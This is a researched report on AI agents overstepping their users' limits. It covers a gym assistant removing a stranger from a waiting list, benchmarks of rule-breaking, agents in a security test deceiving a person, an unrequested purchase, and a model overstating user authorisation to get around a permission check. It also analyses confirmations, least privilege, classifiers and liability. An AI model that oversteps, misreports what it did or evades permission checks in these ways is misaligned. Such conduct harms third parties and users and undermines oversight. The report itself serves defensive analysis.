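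Lee and colleagues also varied the pressure on the agent to finish the task. In half of these runs, the agent had instructions to complete it, and if it stopped early, the framework prompted it to continue up to six times. The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 openly available models broke the rule.

| Where the rule appeared | Without the push to finish | With the push to finish |
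|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When pushed to finish a task, the models broke rules found in documents about five times as often as rules given by the user. They had usually noticed the document rules they broke. In 98.3% of these violations, the rule had appeared on the model's screen before it first used a work tool. An AI judge read a sample of 98 of them and found that the model had written the rule in its reasoning in 87. The models usually went ahead to achieve the user's goal.

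Li and colleagues found something similar when they showed models their own misconduct afterwards and asked them to judge it. Seven of the 11 models that had cheated classified at least 82% of their violations as unethical. This is weaker evidence, because asking a model to judge conduct prompts it to look for faults in a way that the original task did not.

These results suggest that models give more weight to a rule when it comes from the user. In the gym case, only Andrew gave the assistant instructions. The gym set the booking limit, and the assistant had to infer from common sense that the first member wanted to keep their place. An assistant that ranks its user's wishes above everything else it reads would be prone to removing that member, even if it had not forgotten anything.

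Pushing the agent to finish also increases violations, but its effect is uneven. Half of the additional violations happened before the framework had sent the agent back to work even once, so an opening instruction to keep going was enough to cause them. With the push to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

Lee and colleagues did not test any Claude model. Their agents had nobody to ask, whereas Andrew was exchanging messages with his assistant. Every scenario also put the goal in conflict with a rule. Most real bookings involve no such conflict, so 43.6% is not an estimate of the share of everyday tasks that go wrong.

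In the gym case, a lost instruction is the least likely of the four explanations, because the exchange seems to have been short and Andrew is not known to have set a limit that the assistant could lose. But the assistant may have misread the situation. It called the cancellation a test and later proposed a dry run, which would make sense if it had expected the server to refuse or had not realized that a successful test would take away somebody's place.

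### Skill at finding software flaws

Schneier concluded from the gym case that if anything has a vulnerability, "AIs are going to find and exploit them." The assistant almost certainly needed some of this skill to remove anyone, because it had to work out how the booking system's API handled cancellations and notice that one check was missing. An older assistant that could only press the buttons on the page would have told Andrew to wait.

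The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person into accepting harmful code. The person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

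The conditions were very different from those of a consumer product. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Some of its prompts were also faulty and made the challenge falsely appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

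The faulty prompts don't fully explain why agents went out of scope, since some did so in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Skill doesn't fully explain it either. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run in 35, which included both of its out-of-scope actions, and the other five models never did in 44 runs. These proportions need careful interpretation, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

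An assistant can also cause trouble on a real website without any hacking skill. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (October 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, had sent police invented information about an unsolved murder during an internal Anthropic test. The police system flagged the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic's safeguards and its delay in disclosing the incident.

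Submitting the tip was overreach if the model was only supposed to look at the page. If its instructions were to complete and submit the form, it followed them, and whoever let it use a live police website was at fault. The website worked as intended in both cases, so fixing flaws like the gym's would not have prevented the tip.

### What newer system cards report

Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, and they take fewer reckless actions on most of its own measures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In a test of destructive actions on business systems, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In another test, which started from partly pre-written transcripts, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

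Progress since then has been less steady. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5, released in June, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. The same month, it acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and AISI's incident followed in July.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). Most were attempts to finish the user's task. An assistant needs many completions for one job. Lee and colleagues' agents made a median of 40 model calls per run when pushed to finish. At 0.01% per call, up to one job in 250 could include an attempt. The true figure is probably lower, because 0.01% is a ceiling and several attempts may occur in one job, but a popular assistant handles so many jobs that even a lower rate could produce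 many attempts.

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. The company's monitoring had still caught rare cases in which the model worked around a broken permission check, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". This closely resembles the problem at the gym, and it suggests that relying on the model's own description of what the user wants is a weakness in a permission check.

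Other developers' newer models have not always improved. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found lower violation rates in five and higher rates in four. Only two of the changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. All of these models are now some way behind the newest ones, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that an upgrade fixes the problem.

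### Mitchell's and Hobbhahn's readings

Researchers disagree about what the test incidents reveal. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees them as examples of specification gaming, an old problem. The agents in these tests were supposed to find exploits, and people had placed them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks saying an AI "went rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident.

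The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly says that the agents in Anthropic's incidents did "exactly what human beings told them to do" (quoted in Ahmed 2026, *'Going rogue'*). Ahmed adds that calling agents rogue is convenient for AI companies because it makes their own responsibility less visible.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems pursue goals deceptively. He emphasises that agents repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised when those methods looked useful. Several developers have reported this, although all of them have strong financial reasons to prevent it, so he suspects that the tendency is hard to remove and not specific to one company's training. He says the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

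Both sides accept that the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, and neither side's explanation depends on the agents having had aims of their own. The two sides disagree about how much of the behaviour would remain if people set the task up properly.

Mitchell's reading fits the security tests fairly well, but Seth's wording is too strong for AISI's incident, since nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. Mitchell's reading is also harder to apply to the gym case, where Andrew asked about a waiting list and didn't request a hack. Mitchell could reply that Andrew's set-up and the programmer's missing check were human decisions too.

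In the two benchmarks, models broke rules during ordinary office work unrelated to hacking, which supports Hobbhahn's reading. But some models hardly ever did so, which counts against the idea that developers can't prevent it. His point about incentives is weaker than it first appears, because developers also earn money from agents that finish the job, as Anthropic's praise for the airline upgrade shows.

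Treating the security incidents as repeated measurements of one tendency is also risky. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out to Scientific American that they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. Martin saw one common failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

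Results for Claude models are mixed. Opus 4.7 committed no violations in Li and colleagues' office tasks, while Mythos 5 committed most of the violations in AISI's test. The set-up may matter more than the model, as Mitchell would expect, or Claude may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, and thought this might modestly reduce its bad behaviour.

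### Evidence from ordinary use

Data from ordinary consumer use could distinguish the two readings much better than another security test. The most useful cases would be those where the assistant has no permitted way to do what the user asked, such as when a class is full or a ticket is non-refundable, because an assistant that can simply make the booking has little reason to overreach. Neither Mitchell nor Hobbhahn has made the predictions in this table, but the predictions follow fairly naturally from each view.

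| What researchers would compare | If the set-up is mostly to blame | If the tendency is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Full classes, with normal filters and access | Overreach is very rare | Overreach recurs at a noticeable rate |
| Requests with and without an explicit limit | A clear limit removes nearly all of it | A good deal remains |
| Assistants from different developers | Rates depend mainly on how people configured them | Rates stay similar under the same configuration |

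Researchers would need the user's exact words, a record of what the assistant read and did, and enough bookings to detect rare cases of overreach. If overreach happens once in 10,000 bookings, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. A sample of 100,000 with no cases would make a rate above about three in 100,000 unlikely.

News reports can't supply these figures because they leave out the bookings that went well and probably miss most of those that didn't. The public knows about the gym case because the assistant told Andrew what it had done and he wrote about it. If it had told him only that he was now third, he would probably have been pleased and had no reason to write about it.

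The companies behind hosted assistants could count these cases from their own logs, with their users' consent. Counting them would be harder for OpenClaw, because it runs on users' own machines and no company automatically holds a record of what all those assistants did.

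## Permissions, confirmations and spending limits

Users can limit what an assistant is able to do and require it to ask before taking certain actions. These controls differ mainly in what enforces them. A written instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a bank will decline a payment over the spending limit whatever the model does.

### Written instructions

The easiest control to set up is a sentence in the request, such as "don't cancel anything without asking me". It can cover situations the user never thought of, but nothing outside the model enforces it, so an assistant that ignores the instruction or loses it from its context can still act.

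In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant mass-deleted the email of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta. In posts that Willison reproduces, she says she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she says, was so big that the framework summarised the earlier text, a step called compaction, and her instruction was lost. If she is right, the deletions were an error rather than overreach.

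Yue's screenshot shows that the assistant kept running delete commands while she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" at one-minute intervals. A lost instruction doesn't explain this, because compaction is unlikely to have removed such new messages. The framework may have held them back until the current run finished, but that is a guess. Either way, users need a way to stop the program that doesn't depend on the model reading a message.

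Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. That seems harsh, since her instruction was clear. A framework could keep such instructions in a file and reload them after every compaction. This would prevent the agent from losing them, but wouldn't ensure that it follows them.

### Confirmations

A confirmation is a request for the user to approve a specific action before the assistant takes it. It lets the user stop an unwanted action even if no rule forbids it. The model can't skip the request if the framework blocks the tool call until the user presses a button, but if the model decides when to ask, it may not ask when it should.

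In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an early consumer assistant that controlled its own web browser, bought eggs that its user had only asked it to find. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who was testing Operator, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged in to grocery delivery services for it. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen there for $13.19. Fowler found out when his credit card app sent him an alert.

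The eggs cost $31.43 with the tip, delivery and other fees. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the same total. Fowler had asked Operator for a search, so the purchase went beyond his request. OpenAI told him that Operator should have asked for confirmation before buying anything. In the column, which the NZ Herald republished, the company says it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This wording suggests that confirmation depended on the model to request it, and that no separate software blocked the order.

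Newer products have had similar gaps. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft harms nobody, but the researchers found no way to prevent this behaviour except by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no way to approve or deny its actions in its remote browser, where it opened Gmail freely. Companies update these products often, so the details may have changed.

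### Previews before a change

A confirmation is not much use if the user can't tell what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts that ask only "Allow this action?", because users essentially have to guess. A preview instead shows the effect of an action before it happens. At the gym, an assistant could have asked Andrew to approve "Cancel reservation 48213", which sounds routine, or it could have asked, "Remove another member from the waiting list? I may not be able to put them back." Andrew would probably have refused the second request, given how alarmed he was afterwards.

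Sometimes the effect of an action depends on what the assistant did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only the last step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoices.

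Each of the 80 volunteers approved or denied 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. A quarter of the volunteers saw an ordinary prompt with a short description. A second group also saw the exact details of the action, and a third saw those details plus the user's original instruction and a full log. The last group saw the same facts as the third, but with the relevant steps linked and a sentence describing their combined effect.

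| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals further, but this difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt.

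A preview also has to be accurate, and an assistant that has misunderstood a website will write a misleading preview of what it is about to do there. Hossain and colleagues therefore built their previews from a record of the assistant's tool calls instead of its own description of them. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations, so roughly one in ten would have reached the user without the relevant warning.

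### Least privilege and limited credentials

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access its task needs. For example, an assistant with no access to a messaging account can't send messages from it. This control doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on the user paying attention when the assistant acts.

Chris Boyd's experience with OpenClaw shows the risk of giving an assistant more access than its task requires. His news digest needed only some news sites and one email address, and it already worked when he gave OpenClaw access to iMessage as well. The assistant then flooded him, his wife and random contacts with messages, he told Bloomberg Law (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). The published account of the incident is Boyd's own. If he had wanted the digest in iMessage too, he could have been protected from the flood by a limit of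 a few messages an hour, and permission to message only his own number would have kept it from reaching anyone else.

Least privilege is harder to apply on ordinary websites, because a login usually opens the whole account. Gyms, for example, rarely offer members a second password that can book classes but not cancel them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that fine-grained rules are much harder to apply to assistants that operate browsers, computers and phones, because a click at a particular place on a screen has a less clearly defined meaning than a tool such as "read calendar".

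Some services let software use a credential that covers only one task or expires after a set time. For example, a credential might let an assistant book one class on Tuesday and expire at midnight. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies gave employees broad roles because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every job. An assistant's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs each time. Withholding all other permissions prevents the assistant from misusing them, however capable the model is.

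Software that limits an assistant's permissions has to predict what a task will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack on a code repository that a read-only credential would have prevented, but the user's next task, repairing a failing build, would have required write access. Developers who don't want tasks interrupted by missing permissions have a reason to grant too much access, and models tend to use the extra access. In tests the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

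An expiry date on a permission prevents an assistant from acting on an old request, but not from overstepping before that date. Short expiry dates also conflict with some useful tasks, such as monitoring a waiting list for a week. Expiry only helps if it ends the access. Michael and Roesner found that in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, old sessions kept any folder permissions the user had given them, and the app had no setting to revoke those permissions.

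Even a well-chosen permission does more to limit where an assistant acts than what it does there. Permission to manage a user's flights, for example, lets an assistant cancel a ticket as well as look up its refund terms. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described assistants that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more there than expected.

### Spending caps

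A bank, card issuer or payment app can enforce a spending cap. For example, the user might put $50 on a separate card and give the assistant only that card. This limits the financial damage from any mistake, including one caused by a hidden instruction on a web page, and the user has nothing more to do after a five-minute setup.

A spending cap has to be low enough to block small unwanted purchases. A $20 limit would have stopped Operator from buying Fowler's eggs, but a $50 limit would not. A $50 cap on single purchases would also allow ten purchases of $40, so the user needs a limit on total spending as well. Both limits have to cover every card the assistant can use, including cards saved with other services. Fowler never gave Operator his card number, but the grocery services had his cards on file.

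Spending caps don't work well against charges that arrive later. A prepaid card would not necessarily have saved the Instinct user from a $200 restaurant fee, because the card could decline the charge and the restaurant could still ask for the money. Caps also don't prevent losses that involve no payment. An assistant can waste a $400 ticket by cancelling a flight, or cost a stranger their place on a waiting list, without spending anything.

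### Logs and undo

A log lets the user discover a mistake in time to act on it, although it can't prevent the mistake. Fowler's card alert was a kind of log, and it was more accurate than Operator's report, which gave the total as $19.68.

Software can restore a deleted file only if it has a copy, and if someone has edited the folder since, putting the old version back may destroy newer work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes experiments with files, databases and browsers in which recovery depended on both the saved state and later changes. Waghmare and Sufi propose giving every tool one of five reversibility ratings, so that an assistant can check before it acts whether a mistake would be permanent. Tools are difficult to rate, though. Existing labels disagreed with the researchers' draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools, and the draft ratings still need independent checking.

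An assistant has even less control over what happens on other people's computers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, calls undo the rarest capability in the systems it covers and finds it even rarer for outside effects such as payments or deletions. The gym's system, for example, let Andrew's account remove somebody but not put them back. An assistant shouldn't assume it can reverse an action just because it could perform it.

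For actions it can reverse, an assistant could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user objects. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests this as an alternative to asking every time. A countdown would suit adding a class to a calendar, but not cancelling a flight while the user is asleep.

### Which control would have stopped which act

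The service can also remedy this itself by checking authorisation on every request. The check takes a few lines of code and protects customers from every assistant, including badly configured ones, and from people who write requests by hand.

The table applies the controls to the early gym booking, the removal of the first-place member, and the flight that Instinct reportedly cancelled when its user asked about the terms. It assumes all three happened as reported, which is uncertain for the early booking and the flight cancellation.

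| Control | Early gym booking | Waiting-list removal | Flight cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Perhaps, if it said to obey booking limits | Perhaps, if it said to leave others' bookings alone | Perhaps, if it said to change nothing |
| Confirmation with a bare prompt | Unlikely | Uncertain | Probably |
| Confirmation with a clear preview | Only if Andrew minded breaking the limit | Very probably | Very probably |
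| Access that excludes cancelling | No | Yes, if the framework enforced it | Yes |
| Credential for one task | Yes, if it specified the date and the server checked | Only if the server checked it | Yes, if it allowed only reading |
| Credential that expires | No | No | No |
| Spending cap | No | No | No |
| Log with undo | Andrew could cancel the booking afterwards | No | Only if the airline restored the ticket |
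| Authorisation check by the service | Only if it included the date | Yes | No |

The gym's check would have stopped the removal no matter what Andrew or his assistant did. But an airline's server would have accepted the flight cancellation even with perfect security, because the ticket belonged to the user, so a confirmation is the better safeguard in that case.

A restriction on Andrew's credential might not have worked at the gym, because the server apparently was not checking permissions on cancellations. The framework could instead have blocked every cancellation before it left Andrew's machine. That would have worked even with a faulty server, but Andrew would have had to cancel his own classes by hand.

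### The cost of asking

Asking users to confirm every step would be safe if they read every prompt, but an assistant takes many steps. Suppose a booking task needs 40 requests, of which 37 only read something, such as the timetable or the price list. The other three change something, and one of those affects another customer. The table compares confirming every request with confirming only the changes, using the 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on an ordinary prompt.

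| | Approve everything | Approve only changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 3 |
| Prompts about harmless reading | 37 | 0 |
| Time spent answering | About 11 minutes | 49 seconds |
| Share of prompts that affect another customer | 1 in 40 | 1 in 3 |

Most people can book a gym class themselves in less than eleven minutes. Asking users to approve only changes also leaves time for better prompts. The fullest previews in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33.2 seconds each, so three would take about 100 seconds.

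The drawback is that software has to recognise which requests change something, and it can get this wrong. Let *m* be the chance that it mistakes the harmful request for harmless reading. Let *a* be the chance that the user refuses that request when it is one of three, and *b* the chance when it is one of 40. Asking only about changes stops the harm with probability (1 − *m*)*a*, so asking about everything is safer only if

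*b* > (1 − *m*)*a*

Yan tested a classifier that sorted tools by their consequences. The test included deliberately difficult tools, and the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. If the miss rate, *m*, is 14%, asking about everything is safer only if seeing 40 prompts instead of three reduces the user's chance of refusing the harmful request by less than 14%.

If the third change would harm the other customer, a confirmation prompt is the wrong control, because the user can't consent on that customer's behalf.

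### How carefully people read prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, runs commands on the user's computer. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and people may also read it more carefully.

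To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for what appeared to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful at home. The test setting doesn't explain the decline during a session as easily, and that decline is much bigger than the 14% in the example above.

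Other research points the same way. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often by switching the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

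Yan's study is closer to the work of a personal assistant. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but the participants blocked only 53.9% of them.

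People who answered ten prompts were no stricter than those who answered 18, which suggests that fewer prompts don't always make people more attentive. Fatigue may have little effect in short sessions but a large effect in long ones, which would also fit Anthropic's figures.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Even with time to think, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the assistant asked. All of the simulated assistant's attempts to read private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach there, but just 10 of 35 people chose it.

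However, some approvals in Yan's study were deliberate choices rather than lapses. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People were evidently reading at least some of the prompts, and many may have been glad to have the assistant make the call. Participants also had no real money or privacy at stake.

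### Claude Code's new default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and command in March 2026. Anthropic announced on 7 August that, from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. Business customers on Enterprise plans and developers using the API still had to opt in.

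Claude Code still asks the user for approval in some cases. Its classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic's main argument is that the classifier reviews commands better than people do in practice. In the study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Many users had already given up on prompts, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Among sampled sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

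This is a good case for auto mode over approving actions out of habit, though all of the evidence for it comes from the company selling the product. The comparison of flagged sessions is the weakest evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The classifier also missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. Yan cites an outside test in which it missed some unauthorised actions after deliberately ambiguous requests. Andrew's question about the waiting list was also ambiguous.

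On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change therefore reaches non-programmers who use Claude for everyday tasks. Anthropic notes that its safety data are specific to Claude Code. In a coding project, the classifier can check whether a repository is private before allowing an upload. It may have much less information when a gym's server accepts only a reservation number.

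*Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission. This is useful if the second path is safer. The risk is that an assistant blocked from canceling a stranger's reservation will look for another way to move its user up the list. A block is therefore better if it includes the reason.

### Proof of identity and approval

A shop that receives an order from an assistant may want to know which assistant placed it and what the customer approved. Payment companies have been building systems to provide this information.

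Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved assistants send merchants information that distinguishes the assistants from malicious bots and helps show which customer they are acting for. This gives merchants an alternative to banning all assistants. The protocol provides no information about an assistant that logs in as its user and never identifies itself.

The main schemes for proving that a user approved a purchase are Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. They are complementary, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure login. AP2 defines how a user's authorisation reaches everyone involved in a purchase, and Verifiable Intent provides evidence they can check.

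AP2 calls the authorisation a mandate. Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $120 and won't be present when the assistant buys them. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

1. The assistant drafts an open mandate containing the limits, such as the type of shoe and the maximum price.
2. A trusted screen, which ordinary code must run without any AI model, shows the draft to the user, who signs it digitally. Any later change to the text would invalidate the signature.
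3. The assistant finds a pair for $110, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order.
4. The assistant signs a closed mandate for that exact order and presents it along with the user's open one.
5. The shop checks the order against the user's limits, and the payment provider checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this, so a persuasive model can't talk its way past them.

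The open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows. The assistant can't offer it to a second shop unless the first has rejected it, so one approval can't be used to buy five pairs. The process is simpler when the user is present, because they see and sign the finished order.

A mandate would very probably have prevented the egg purchase if Instacart had required one. Fowler would have had to sign either a limit in advance or the finished order, and he did not yet intend to buy anything. But Instacart accepted an ordinary order from a logged-in account, and an assistant can still buy without a mandate at any shop that does the same.

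#### What a mandate cannot prove

A signature shows that somebody approved a text, but not that they read it or that it expressed what they wanted. In AP2, the assistant works out what the user is asking for and then writes the mandate, but the specification does not cover how it interprets the request. If the assistant misunderstands "find me shoes" as "buy me shoes", it can write a well-formed mandate for a purchase the user did not request. The user then has to notice the mistake on the signing screen, and the evidence on prompts suggests that many would not.

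Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents Verifiable Intent as a way to check whether an agent did "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". Its record can be used to check a purchase against the written limits, but it can't show that the assistant did nothing else on the website. For example, an assistant could buy the correct shoes with a valid mandate and also delete the customer's saved addresses.

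Many of the acts in the disputed cases, such as removing the gym member, involve no payment, so a payment mandate would not apply to them. A mandate also records only the user's consent, not that of a stranger on a waiting list.

#### How far the schemes have spread

In March 2026 Mastercard published the Verifiable Intent specification and said it would build the specification into its own payment service for AI agents over the following months. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that on 28 April the FIDO Alliance set up one group to develop standards for identifying agents and another for their payments. The alliance took over AP2 from Google and received Verifiable Intent from Mastercard. At the same time, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added support for purchases made when the user isn't present.

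The payment networks have many AI partners, but few consumers use them so far. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that number within months. Visa's chief executive said consumer use was "still very early". Visa processed 281 billion transactions during the year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Mastercard has since announced partnerships with OpenAI and Tencent, according to *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026).

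Research that Mastercard cited in July estimated that agents are involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide but only 0.2% of their value, which would make the average purchase through an agent worth half as much as the average online purchase. People may be trying assistants on small purchases first. The estimate counts all purchases through agents, and the share with a signed mandate could be much smaller.

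### Official advice to users

In its notice about the gym case, ASD advises individuals to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to avoid giving agents broad access or authority to make decisions, and to have a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do. ASD considers this particularly important where an agent deals with other companies' services or may affect other users.

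The first part would not have helped Andrew much, because booking a gym class looks low-risk. ASD's point about other users fits his case much better, since a waiting list is made up of other users.

ASD doesn't specify how often an agent should ask for approval. A user who tried to approve all 40 requests in the earlier example would be following the advice, but might be paying little attention by the end. It is probably better for the user to ask for a plan first, let the assistant read freely, and have the framework require approval for every booking, payment, message and cancellation. The user can also give the assistant a card with a low limit and disconnect accounts it no longer needs. For a gym class, this means reading one plan and answering two or three prompts, which is less work than watching the timetable for a free place.

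## Who is liable when an assistant oversteps

An assistant that oversteps cannot itself be held liable, because it is not a legal person. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC about the gym case, as quoted in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. The article lists four parties that might be liable: Andrew, the developers of OpenClaw, the company whose model did the reasoning, and the gym. It reports that there is little settled law for deciding which of them is responsible.

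Courts don't have to hold only one party liable, and they often split a loss between several careless parties. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant, and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. But someone who contributed to an accident is liable only if they also broke a legal duty.

### The case for charging each candidate

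Users choose the assistant, give it a login and stand to gain from what it does, while a stranger on a waiting list has no say. Ciaran Martin made this point more broadly to Scientific American, saying that humans create agents and give them tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that". The user's best reply is that this also covers the creators, who have tested the assistant thousands of times, whereas the user typed one message and couldn't foresee what the assistant would do next.

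A company that runs a hosted assistant, as Spear Street does with Instinct, decides which actions need confirmation and can change this for every customer at once. It can also spread the cost of mistakes across all jobs. If one job in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $200, covering the losses costs two cents a job. The company could object that it would be insuring people against their own vague requests. That objection is fair when a customer says "do whatever it takes", but not when the customer only asked to see the cancellation terms.

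It is harder to hold anyone liable for OpenClaw. Niusha Shafiabady told Information Age that it gives a model tools and access "without strong guardrails". If leaving out the guardrails was careless, it is unclear who should be liable. More than 900 people contributed to version 2.0, and a contributor who fixed a calendar bug had no control over how the assistant treats waiting lists. An open-source framework may also have no company behind it, and so no revenue or insurance to pay a claim. A claimant would do better to sue a business that sells a hosted version.

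The developer's training of the model produced the behaviour that caused the trouble. If Andrew's assistant ran on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already called that model "overly agentic" in its system card, so the company could hardly describe reckless behaviour as unforeseeable. Anthropic's best reply is that it did not know which accounts Andrew had connected, and that the same model could not have removed anyone without a login to the gym. It could also point to its published warning, but few people read a technical report on the model before installing a booking assistant, so the warning is better evidence of what Anthropic knew than of what Andrew knew.

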